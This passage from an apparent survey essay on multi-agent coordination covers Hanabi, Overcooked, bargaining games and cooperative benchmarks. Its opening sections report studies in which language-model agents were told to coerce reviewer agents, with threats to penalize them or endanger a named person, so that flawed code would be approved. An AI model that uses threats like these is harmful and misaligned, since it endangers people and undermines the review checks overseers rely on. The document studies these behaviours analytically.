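Language-model agents do exchange reasons, which makes it harder to tell what a threat achieved. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one agent sought another's approval for something the reviewer had grounds to reject, such as code with a security flaw. In the coercion runs, the proposer had tools that could penalize the reviewer or put a named person at greater risk. Instructing the proposer to coerce raised the approval rate by an average of 5.7 percentage points across three review settings. Part of that increase may come from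 extra chances to approve, because the coercion runs continued after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision.

Most approvals that followed a threat had another possible explanation. Of these 943 approvals, 99.7% came either in the reviewer's first reply, when it might have approved anyway, or after the proposer had also argued its case, when the arguments might have persuaded it. Proposers that threatened more did not win more approvals. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made a threat in these settings and won approval in 18% of runs, the same rate as Kimi K2.6, which threatened in 98% of its runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened in every run and won approval in 13% and 12% of runs, respectively.

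When the reviewers approved, they never gave the threat as a reason. They may have ignored it, but Smith and colleagues point out that the arguments could also have let them back down without admitting it. A cleaner test of the threat's effect would send the reviewer identical arguments with and without it. In the foraging game, researchers can do something similar by removing the Tyrant's power to penalise and retraining the group.

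Measuring how often agents make threats is easier than measuring whether threats change behaviour. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* describes a 2026 benchmark in which a manager agent faces a subordinate that refuses a task. Anthropic's models did not escalate to threats, but this result doesn't show whether a threat would have changed the subordinate's behaviour.

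### Is yielding a form of coordination?

One objection is that the Tyrant's group has coordinated successfully, though on bad terms. An agent that yields to a credible threat avoids a clash, just as a player in the Battle of the Exes avoids a collision by always leaving the better shop to a dominant partner. If the group collects as much as a symmetric one, it hasn't missed a pattern that would earn more in total. Force even helped in the harvesting game, where the apples recovered once the agents began shooting one another.

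The objection is right that a group that avoids collisions and waste has coordinated in that sense, however unfair the terms are. But researchers who describe high reward as "consensus" are claiming more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Aquinas's view that coercion is a kind of necessity that one agent's actions impose on another. Compliance under such pressure is weak evidence that an agent accepts the arrangement. In the Tyrant's case, then, high reward hides the lack of free agreement, but not necessarily a coordination failure.

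The difference matters because the arrangement may depend on the threat. If the Tyrant leaves or can no longer punish, the others lose that reason to give way and may start competing for the same food. Threats also coordinate agents only when the target yields. Smith and colleagues tested this in negotiations over a meeting time. Agents told to coerce got their preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% for agents told to negotiate fairly. But 44.7% of the coercive negotiations ended with no meeting at all, although a shorter limit on the number of turns may have inflated that figure. The coercive agent had often rejected a compromise that would have left both agents better off.

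## Hanabi, Overcooked and bargaining games: agents that coordinate only with their training partners

Like the Tyrant's arrangement, a convention can fail when one agent is replaced, even if all the agents want the same outcome. The rewards the original partners earn together don't reveal this weakness.

### Choosing among identical levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten identical levers. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise.

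Two agents that learn together soon solve this game. If both happen to pull lever 7 early on, they earn a point and pull it more often. Another pair may settle on lever 3 in the same way. Each pair then scores 1 in every episode, but an agent from the first pair would never match an agent from the second. On average, agents from separate training runs match one time in ten. Researchers use the term "zero-shot coordination" for the task of working with a partner an agent has never trained with.

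To measure the problem, researchers train S pairs separately and then mix them. Let J(i, j) be the average reward when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give these formulas:

Self-play average = (1 / S) × sum of J(i, i) over all runs

Cross-play average = (1 / [S(S − 1)]) × sum of J(i, j) over all i ≠ j

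Suppose five runs settle on levers 3, 3, 7, 1 and 9. In self-play, the agents from each run choose the same lever, so the average score is 1. Of the 20 ordered combinations of different runs, only the two that pair the first run with the second earn a point, so the cross-play average is 0.1. The self-play average would be 1 whichever levers the runs had chosen, so it doesn't measure whether different runs agree.

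### Hanabi with a partner from another run

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build five stacks of coloured cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can spend a hint to point out, for example, all the blue cards in a partner's hand. Players can also give a hint a second meaning, such as "play your oldest card", if they all understand it that way.

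Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with each of four methods, using several network designs and random seeds. They started with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which was the best reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi at the time. They trained some agents on an auxiliary task, predicting which of their own cards they could play or discard. They also added their own method, Other-Play, to some agents.

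| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, while the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. In one failing pair, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

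Other-Play disrupts such codes by randomly relabelling the colours for each agent during training, so that one agent's blue may be the other's red. The general method uses the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. If J(π¹, π²) is the reward two policies earn together, Other-Play maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all symmetries φ, instead of J(π¹, π²) itself.

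Suppose one of the ten levers is worth only 0.9 and the other nine are worth 1. Agents trained by ordinary self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 with their training partners, but two such agents from separate runs match only one time in nine, for an average cross-play score of 0.11. Relabelling shuffles the nine identical levers but leaves the 0.9 lever recognisable, so Other-Play agents choose it and score 0.9 in both self-play and cross-play.

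Other-Play requires the researcher to know the symmetries in advance, and relabelling colours doesn't rule out every private code. One agent learned to use any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play but only 17.36 in cross-play. The paper's method makes agents interpret a partner's moves as if they came from a fixed reference policy. Its simplest version scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, so anyone who needs agents that can work with strangers would choose the wrong method if they compared only self-play scores.

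### When the partner is a person

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. They averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a published self-play agent. They lost all their lives, which ends the game early, in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Both agents played the same 20 decks, with different people on each deck. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 decks, worse on three and the same on two.

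The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so cross-play can also hide a failure if the test partners are too similar. However, the two agents came from different training setups, so Other-Play may not explain the whole difference. The experiment also lacks scores for pairs of people, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from clashing conventions and how much from the players' own mistakes.

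Wolski and colleagues examined whether changing only the seed makes cross-play too easy. They trained Other-Play agents for Yokai, a newer cooperative card-game benchmark, using 22 versions of the training code. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly even in self-play. In cross-play, agents averaged 4.89 when paired within the same version and 4.85 when paired across versions. For this method and game, changing the seed was a fair substitute for having other programmers rewrite the code. It is a weaker substitute for human partners, who don't learn the game through any version of the algorithm.

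Cross-play pairings share agents, so their scores are not independent. If three of eight agents are weak, 18 of the 28 possible pairs include a weak one. The 28 scores therefore contain much less information than 28 separate experiments would, and error bars that ignore the overlap are too narrow.

### Closing the gap in Hanabi

A small change to an ordinary training method has since removed most of the gap. Many methods give agents a bonus for keeping their choices random (high entropy), to stop them from settling on a strategy too early. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) raised the weight of this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05, or to 0.08 with five players. After training, the agents always took their most probable action.

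| Players | Self-play, small bonus | Cross-play, small bonus | Self-play, large bonus | Cross-play, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With four players, the smaller bonus gives the better self-play score but a cross-play score of almost zero. Each average comes from only four or five runs, but differences of 20 points are far too large to be due to chance. A different network design also narrowed the remaining five-player gap, with scores of 23.73 and 23.59.

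The bonus works because a private code helps only when the partner follows it reliably. If the partner often acts at random, actions that make sense without a code do better. Forkel and colleagues prove that, with a large enough bonus, an idealised version of the learning process reaches the same joint policy from any starting point.

That policy isn't always good. In one example, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a signal on or off without losing points, but "on" has no agreed meaning. Two pairs with opposite codes earn 10 points in self-play and −10 when they swap partners. Alice can also give up 3 points to reveal the animal, which yields 7 with any sensible Bob, or quit for 1 point. A large bonus leads the agents to reveal. If Alice has to give up 8 points to reveal the animal, doing so would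 still yield 2 with a sensible Bob, but she learns to quit because a partially random Bob may guess wrong even after seeing the animal.

The method would also miss the odd lever that Other-Play finds. Against a partner that pulls levers at random, a full-value lever earns 0.10 on average and the odd one earns 0.09, so randomness gives an agent no reason to choose the lever that strangers could agree on. In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap only by making the bonus so large that the agents could barely learn the game.

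### Overcooked and its successor

In Overcooked, two players cook and serve soup in a small shared kitchen. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a model of human play from recorded games and trained an agent to work with it. Agents trained by self-play did well with copies of themselves, but with the human model they did worse than the agent trained for it. Tests with real people showed the same pattern less strongly.

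Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trace the failures between unfamiliar partners in Overcooked largely to poor coverage of the game's states during training, rather than to incompatible conventions. A new partner leaves pots and plates where the agent never saw them in training, so the agent has not learned how to respond. Under Gross and colleagues' stricter definition, this is not a coordination failure, because the agent can't act well in that situation whatever its partner intends.

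Gessler and colleagues therefore designed OvercookedV2, where players have different information and chance affects what happens. In some of its kitchens, players must work out a way to communicate during the game. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares the original results with new ones. The table gives self-play and then cross-play rewards for three of the six kitchens.

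| Method | Demo Cook Simple | Grounded Coordination Simple | Test-time Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 172 / 36 | 154 / −55 | 194 / −30 |
| Self-play with wider state coverage | 170 / 112 | 156 / −17 | 137 / −12 |
| Other-Play | 149 / 47 | 122 / 4 | 175 / −11 |
| Coding agent, Claude Opus 5 | 198 / 197 | 139 / 130 | 209 / 120 |
| Coding agent, GPT-6 Astra | 198 / 191 | 138 / 137 | 214 / 177 |
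| Coding agent, Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 / 196 | 134 / 134 | 231 / 218 |

Wider coverage tripled the cross-play score in the first kitchen but left it negative in the other two, which supports Gessler and colleagues' claim that the new game tests more than coverage. In the second kitchen, standard self-play has a higher self-play score than any of the coding agents but by far the worst cross-play score.

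A coding agent here is a language model that writes a program to play the game, tests it in self-play and revises it. The program then plays without the model. Chirra and colleagues told the models that their programs had to work with independently written partners, but gave them none to practise with. The models had no internet access and could not see the game's source code. In Yokai with 16 cards, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 8.2 in self-play and 8.0 in cross-play, while a standard learning method scored zero.

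Separate runs of one language model are less independent than separate runs of an ordinary learner, because the model has the same biases in each run. Two programs may therefore agree because the model that wrote them tends to produce the same solution. But Chirra and colleagues found that the programs also worked with those written by models from other families, so the agreement does not depend on a single model. Memorization of the benchmark is also unlikely to explain the agreement, since GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six kitchens.

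The gap between separate runs has almost closed in Hanabi and in most OvercookedV2 kitchens, though Claude Opus 5's programs still lost over 40% of their reward in the Test-time Wide kitchen. There is less evidence about play with people. Chirra and colleagues tested Hanabi with bots, some of which learned from more than 147,000 human games. When the coding agents had a written description of human conventions, their programs played better with a bot that follows those conventions than earlier methods did. Combining the programs with self-play training gave the best results with both kinds of bot.

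### Finding out what a partner can do

Other-Play tries to avoid arbitrary conventions. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) object that people often settle on conventions for personal or historical reasons that analysing the game would not reveal. They train an agent to discover which of several conventions its partner can follow.

They first train a population of agents in self-play and measure how well every pair works together. Agents that do well with the same partners count as following the same convention. Next they train intermediate agents that can each adapt to some conventions but not all. The final agent trains with both groups and learns to try a more valuable convention first, then fall back on its partner's convention if the partner doesn't follow.

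The next table gives normalised rewards when every convention has a different value. "Best alternative" is the highest score among the seven other versions tested.

| Task | Fixed partners, best alternative | Fixed partners, ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners, best alternative | ConventionPlay with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions over 20 rounds | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
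| Meeting at one of six landmarks | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Sharing a manufacturing job | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The gains are largest in the manufacturing task, where two agents can stay stuck if each waits for the other to commit. Adaptable agents can therefore still fail to coordinate if neither leads.

In the matching task, ConventionPlay agents spent three to six rounds trying out other conventions with a partner that could not change, while most other agents adopted the partner's convention within one to three. Sriraman and colleagues report that this lowers performance with fixed partners by no more than 5%, but in one version of the manufacturing task, where only some conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 and the best alternative scored 81.3. All the partners were simulated and the tasks had few conventions, so the results don't show how well the method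 would work with people.

### Incompatible ideas of fairness

In all these games the players share a reward, so they don't care which convention they follow as long as it works. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study games in which the players prefer different conventions. One example is a version of "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two people want to attend a concert together but disagree about the composer. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

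| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A welfare function is a rule for ranking outcomes for the group. Three well-known ones give different answers here:

- Utilitarian welfare adds the payoffs. Bach gives 5 and Stravinsky 4, so it favours Bach.
- Egalitarian welfare looks at the smaller payoff. Bach gives 1 and Stravinsky 2, so it favours Stravinsky.
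- Nash welfare multiplies the payoffs. Both concerts give 4, but if the players let a coin toss decide, they expect 3 and 1.5, which gives 4.5.

All three welfare functions treat the players impartially, so a developer could reasonably train agents on any of them. They conflict because the payoffs are asymmetric. If the payoffs for the two concerts were (3, 2) and (2, 3) instead, the coin toss would maximize every impartial welfare function, provided both players could see the coin.

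*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives exact results for the repeated game. Its agents used a form of tit-for-tat in which they learned to maximise a chosen welfare function and punish partners that deviated. Some agents maximised utilitarian welfare, and others maximised an "inequity-averse" function that penalises unequal rewards and therefore favours Stravinsky.

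| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 | Rounds in which they matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 | 100% |
| Both utilitarian, separate runs | 3.87 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Both inequity-averse, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| Both inequity-averse, separate runs | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

The last column follows from the payoffs, since player 1's payoff plus twice player 2's is 6 in every round where the players match and 0 in every round where they don't. In self-play, the utilitarian pair has an Efficiency of almost 1 and the inequity-averse pair has an Equality of 1, so each pair looks successful by its own standard, but when a utilitarian agent plays an inequity-averse one, both get 0.

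This zero was almost inevitable, because one agent had learned to choose Bach and the other Stravinsky. It shows that the agents can't resolve the disagreement, but not how often developers would create one. Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) provides better evidence, because nobody told its agents which outcome to prefer. Each LOLA agent accounts for how its own changes will affect the other's learning. In self-play, the agents earned average payoffs of 2.69 and 1.34, which means they matched about 90% of the time. In cross-play, they averaged 1.30 and 0.70 and matched only 45% of the time, no better than two players tossing separate coins.

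In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from separate runs did cooperate. Mutual cooperation is the best outcome there under all the usual welfare functions, so differences over which one to use could not cause a conflict. A researcher who tested only on that game would conclude that LOLA agents cooperate with partners they did not train with.

### Flexible agents and the partners that exploit them

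As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive agent, which accepts several welfare functions. If it finds that its partner is following another function on its list, it picks again from the list instead of punishing. It punishes only behaviour that no function on the list explains.

They tested this in a more complex game in which two agents collect coins on a grid. Taking certain coins together gives the highest total but favours one player. An inequity-averse agent therefore also lets the disadvantaged player take some coins alone, which a utilitarian agent may mistake for cheating and punish. The maximum score is 1, for the best outcome under either welfare function. Under one assignment of the two norms to the players, inflexible agents scored only 0.12. Making the inequity-averse agent flexible raised this to 0.69, and making the utilitarian agent flexible raised it to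 0.91. With the norms swapped, even inflexible agents scored 0.92.

The earlier draft shows that flexibility has a drawback in the concert game. Before playing, each agent announces which welfare functions it accepts. If the lists overlap, the agents use a function drawn at random from the overlap.

| | Player 2 accepts only utilitarian | Player 2 accepts only inequity-averse | Player 2 accepts both |
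|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts only utilitarian | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts only inequity-averse | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 accepts both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both agents are flexible, player 1 expects a payoff of 3 and player 2 expects 1.5. But if the other stays flexible, player 1 can raise its payoff to 4 by accepting only the utilitarian function, and player 2 can raise its payoff to 2 by accepting only the inequity-averse one. If both hold out, they get nothing. The players therefore have a second conflict, over which welfare function to use.

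A better algorithm wouldn't remove this problem. Suppose player 2's policy is part of a stable arrangement in which both players get 2. If player 1 could get more than 2 by insisting on Bach, it would, and the arrangement would not be stable. Player 2 must therefore make insistence unprofitable, which means refusing to accommodate even a partner that sincerely follows the utilitarian norm. In a pure coordination game such as the levers, a flexible player loses nothing, because both players are equally happy with every match.

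### Teams that never change partners

One reply to these results is that a team deployed exactly as trained doesn't need to work with strangers. Hu and colleagues treat training such a team as a separate problem from zero-shot coordination. If a company trains a fleet of warehouse robots together and always replaces them together, their private code does no harm, and self-play is the right test of how well they will work. Requiring good cross-play could make them worse. In the lever game with the odd lever, the team would lose a tenth of its reward to gain an ability it never uses.

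The reply no longer holds if the company changes the team by retraining one robot after a fault, adding robots from a later training run or letting a person take over. Testing each new version with the old one would catch many such problems before deployment. Poor state coverage can also hurt a team that never changes, since a dropped box or a broken wheel may put the robots in situations they never met in training.

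Some agents are meant to interact with agents they never trained with. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which must deal with one another in unfamiliar traffic every day. Agents that negotiate for different companies are in the same position, and their owners may also disagree about what a fair deal is.

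## Cooperative benchmarks: high returns without memory or observation

Even when a team plays only with its training partners, its score can overstate what it has learned. In several popular cooperative benchmarks where each agent sees only part of the situation, agents without memory earn as much as agents with memory, and in some tasks agents do well without seeing anything at all. A high return on these benchmarks therefore does not by itself show that agents can work out what they cannot see and act on it together, though researchers often take it as evidence that they can.

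The usual model of these tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. All the agents share one reward, but each must act on its own observations, which may leave out much of the true state. A warehouse robot has to remember a blocked aisle it passed a minute ago, and may have to use a teammate's detour to infer a blockage it hasn't seen.

An ideal agent would use its whole history to estimate both the hidden state and its teammates' likely actions. That calculation is usually infeasible, so researchers typically give each agent a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past observations from one step to the next. An agent with a feed-forward network has no such summary and reacts only to its current observation.

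### Winning StarCraft battles without looking

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turns the video game StarCraft II into 14 small battles. Each agent controls one unit, which can see to a distance of nine and shoot to a distance of six. The game's scripted program controls the enemy, and the score is the share of battles won. To win, the agents have to learn tactics such as shooting the same enemy together without firing more shots than it takes to kill it.

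The challenge, known as SMAC, became one of the field's most popular benchmarks, and within a few years algorithms won almost every battle in most scenarios. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, suspected that the battles varied too little. If a game always starts the same way and has no randomness, the same actions always lead to the same states, so a fixed list of actions for each agent can do as well as any policy that uses observations of the battlefield.

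They tested this by training "open-loop" policies, which received only the agent's identity and the current step number. With one standard learning algorithm, these policies matched policies that received full observations on several maps and won often on others. On all but four maps, an open-loop policy trained with at least one of two algorithms learned to play well. Policies with observations did clearly better overall, so observations were useful on many maps, but a high win rate alone was not enough to show that the agents were using them.

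The open-loop agents did coordinate, since their fixed action sequences had to fit together to win the battle. But they could not have responded if the enemy had started somewhere new, and the win rate did not measure this.

SMAC also hid little information that mattered. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability "meaningful" only if one agent sees something that matters to another agent's choice but that the other agent cannot see or infer. In SMAC, units started close together and could see further than they could shoot, so each agent saw most of what it needed.

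SMACv2 randomises starting positions and unit types, and open-loop policies failed on every map. Randomness alone does not give agents private information, so SMACv2 also has a harder version. In its strictest setting, only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it, even when teammates are close to that enemy. The algorithms came close to solving some of these maps when every agent could see every enemy in range, but struggled to reach even modest win rates in the strictest setting.

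### Predicting partners without seeing them

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) introduces the Prediction Game, a task that seems impossible without watching one's partners. At every step, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts the actions of the other three, seeing only what its two neighbours did in the previous step. The agents share a reward for correct predictions.

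The researchers trained recurrent and feed-forward agents, and "blind" versions of both that received no observations, not even of their own past actions. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with programs that cycled through the available actions.

| Agents | Score with training partners | Score with two partners replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
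| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Agents that could not observe did almost as well with their training partners as agents that could, because the agents had become predictable. If every agent always chooses the same action, they can coordinate without observing anything. This is a convention like those in the lever game, and it fails when the partners change.

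The drop after the swap may exaggerate the damage, because the shared reward counts predictions by all four agents and the paper describes the replacement programs' actions but no predictions. If they made none, the highest possible score fell too. Comparing the rows avoids this problem. The sighted agents could have watched their new neighbours and adapted, but they scored about the same as the blind ones, so they had apparently learned to ignore what they saw.

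Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside the cycling programs, which began each episode at a random point in their cycles. Recurrent agents learned to predict the programs well, feed-forward agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The same kind of network could therefore use observations and memory when the task offered no shortcut.

The shortcut is unusually easy in the Prediction Game, because an agent's action has no purpose except to be predicted. MaBrax is a more demanding benchmark in which several agents each control part of a simulated robot's body and earn rewards by making it move forward. Blind agents still earned what the researchers call non-trivial returns with some of the robots, even without a step counter.

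### Comparing agents with and without memory

The same group then examined 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026). They used two versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that improves a policy in small steps. In independent PPO, each agent judges its progress from its own observations. In multi-agent PPO, the learning algorithm also sees the whole state during training, but the trained agents still act on their own observations. They tuned the settings for each scenario and trained recurrent and feed-forward agents with both versions, using ten random seeds for each. They left out multi-agent PPO in the original Overcooked, where every agent already sees everything.

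For each matched pair of training runs they calculated the memory gap:

Memory gap = average return of recurrent agents − average return of feed-forward agents

Memory counted as helpful if a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which considers the direction and relative size of the paired differences, showed a significant advantage. The recurrent agents also had to make some use of their history, according to a measure explained below.

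| Benchmark | What the agents do | Scenarios | Memory helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE) | Move to landmarks or guide each other to them | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | Fight battles modelled on SMAC | 9 | 9 |
| SMAX, randomised maps | Fight battles modelled on SMACv2 | 3 | 3 |
| MaBrax | Control parts of one robot | 5 | 1 |
| Hanabi, two players | Play cards they cannot see | 1 | 0 |
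| Overcooked | Cook in a fully visible kitchen | 5 | 0 |
| OvercookedV2 | Cook with restricted views | 11 | 0 |

Memory helped in 16 of 37 scenarios, or 43%. This percentage depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks. SMAX accounts for 12 of the 16, and memory helped in none of the 17 scenarios from Hanabi and the two versions of Overcooked. The five original Overcooked kitchens have no hidden state for memory to recover, and excluding them raises the share to 16 of 32, or half.

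The differences between suites matter because many researchers test on only one. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 75 papers, half of which used a single environment. A high return in Overcooked is almost no evidence that agents use memory, whereas the best scores in SMAX depend on it. The SMAX results don't carry over directly to SMAC, because Rutherford and colleagues rebuilt the battles without the StarCraft engine and gave them a more capable enemy and different sight ranges.

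A missing advantage also does not prove that memory is useless. A recurrent agent could match a feed-forward one by ignoring its memory, yet in one original Overcooked kitchen the recurrent agents' median return was 220 points lower, so they must have been harder to train. The same difficulty could hide a real benefit of memory in OvercookedV2. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes its Demo Cook Simple kitchen, where only one agent sees the recipe and the other must infer the dish from its partner's behaviour. Recurrent agents earned about 61 points less there than feed-forward ones. Perhaps the visible ingredients were enough to identify the dish, or the recurrent agents learned badly.

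The two papers by Tessera and colleagues also explain the Hanabi result differently. The 2025 paper notes that the agents saw the entire discard pile, which left them less to remember. The 2026 paper says the algorithms made poor use of recurrent networks.

Even where memory helped, the agents may not have inferred any hidden facts. A recurrent network can count steps, and an open-loop policy needed only a step counter on many SMAC maps. The observations Rutherford and colleagues list for SMAX do not include a clock, so some of the recurrent agents' advantage on the original maps could come from counting steps.

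### Measuring how agents depend on one another

Returns can show whether memory pays, but not whether one agent's behaviour depends on another's. For this, Tessera and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. If two agents each go left half the time and always go opposite ways, an observer who sees one agent's move knows the other's, and the mutual information is one bit. If the agents choose independently, it is zero.

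Agents' actions can also match without coordination. Suppose two drivers at separate crossings face lights that always change together, and each goes on green and stops on red. Their actions have a mutual information of one bit, but once an observer knows the lights, seeing one driver tells the observer nothing more about the other. Conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y when Z is already known, and it is zero in this case.

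The study used four conditional measures. In the formulas, O is an agent's current observation, A is its current action, and i and j are two agents:

Use of history = I(history of i; Aᵢ | Oᵢ)

Private information flow = I(history of i, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | history of j, Oⱼ)

Same-moment coupling = I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ)

Directed influence = average over all steps of I(history of i; Aⱼ | history of j)

Use of history measures whether an agent's past helps predict its action once its current observation is known. Private information flow measures whether what a teammate knows helps predict the agent's action, after accounting for everything the agent itself has seen. Same-moment coupling detects fixed roles, such as two agents heading for different landmarks at once. Directed influence measures whether one agent's past helps predict another's next action. The researchers divided each measure by the uncertainty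 left in the action after conditioning, so that it runs from 0 to 1.

In the MPE task Speaker-Listener, one agent sees the goal but cannot move, so it guides a second agent through a narrow message channel. Directed influence was highest in this task, above 0.15. Use of history was highest in Simple Spread, where agents must cover different landmarks without messages. Yet the memory gap was 2.5 in Simple Spread and 14.8 in Speaker-Listener. The returns may be on different scales, but heavy use of history need not bring a large benefit.

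### The permutation null

Estimates of mutual information tend to be above zero in small samples even when there is no dependence. If one agent's four actions are left, right, left, right and another's are the exact opposite, the estimate is one bit. Shuffling the second agent's actions at random gives six possible orders. Two still give one bit, because they match or oppose the first agent's actions throughout, and the other four give zero. The average is a third of a bit, even though the shuffling has destroyed any real connection.

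Tessera and colleagues used such shuffles as a baseline, called a permutation null. They shuffled each agent's actions within each episode, which preserved how often it chose each action but removed any relationship between its actions and everything else. They recalculated the measures and counted a property as present if the original value was above the shuffled average. They took the highest value across agents and then across training set-ups, so a scenario counted as having the property even if only one set-up showed it.

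| Benchmark | Private information flow | Same-moment coupling | Directed influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, randomised maps | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| OvercookedV2 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
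| All | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Ten scenarios had directed influence without same-moment coupling. The randomised SMAX maps fit this pattern best, and the researchers suggest that agents there coordinate by positioning themselves in sequence instead of acting at the same time. In the original Overcooked, coupling was universal and directed influence was less common, which the researchers interpret as a sign of rigid roles.

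MPE was the only suite in which every scenario passed all four tests, including the one for memory. The results support a narrower conclusion than the claim in the paper's abstract that success on these benchmarks "rarely requires genuine Dec-POMDP reasoning". In more than half of the scenarios, a high return is poor evidence that agents use memory to work out hidden facts. The study gives no reason to think that coordination was absent, since the agents showed statistical signs of it in most scenarios.

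### How far to trust the information measures

All four measures describe the policies that PPO learned. Tessera and colleagues point out that a stronger or weaker algorithm could produce a different profile in the same scenario. A high or low value therefore doesn't prove whether the task requires the skill.

The test for whether a property is present is also lenient, because the original value only has to exceed the average of the shuffled ones. A conventional permutation test would require it to exceed about 95% of them. A value that reflects only noise exceeds the average about half the time, and at least one of four independent comparisons would do so 94% of the time. Fewer scenarios than that passed, so the real comparisons don't behave like independent chance events, but passing is still weak evidence on its own.

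A more serious problem is that the estimates show agents without memory using history. A feed-forward agent chooses its action from its current observation alone, so its true use of history must be zero. Yet in four of the five original Overcooked kitchens, feed-forward agents scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on use of history, higher than the recurrent agents, which scored between 0.08 and 0.12. With one MaBrax robot, a feed-forward version scored 0.46 and its recurrent counterpart 0.02. The paper reports that agents used their history in all 37 scenarios, but bias in the estimates could produce that result even if no agent used its history.

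The true value of private information flow is zero for every agent in the study, because an agent can act only on what it has observed and remembered, plus its own random choices. Once these are accounted for, nothing a teammate knows can improve a prediction of the agent's actions. Positive estimates probably arise because the method accounts for the agent's own information imperfectly, so the teammate's overlapping information still improves the prediction. These estimates rise from one in five scenarios in Overcooked to nine in eleven in OvercookedV2, where Gessler and colleagues deliberately hid information from some agents. The rise may still reflect a real difference in what the agents see, but it cannot validate the measure in the way that Tessera and colleagues propose.

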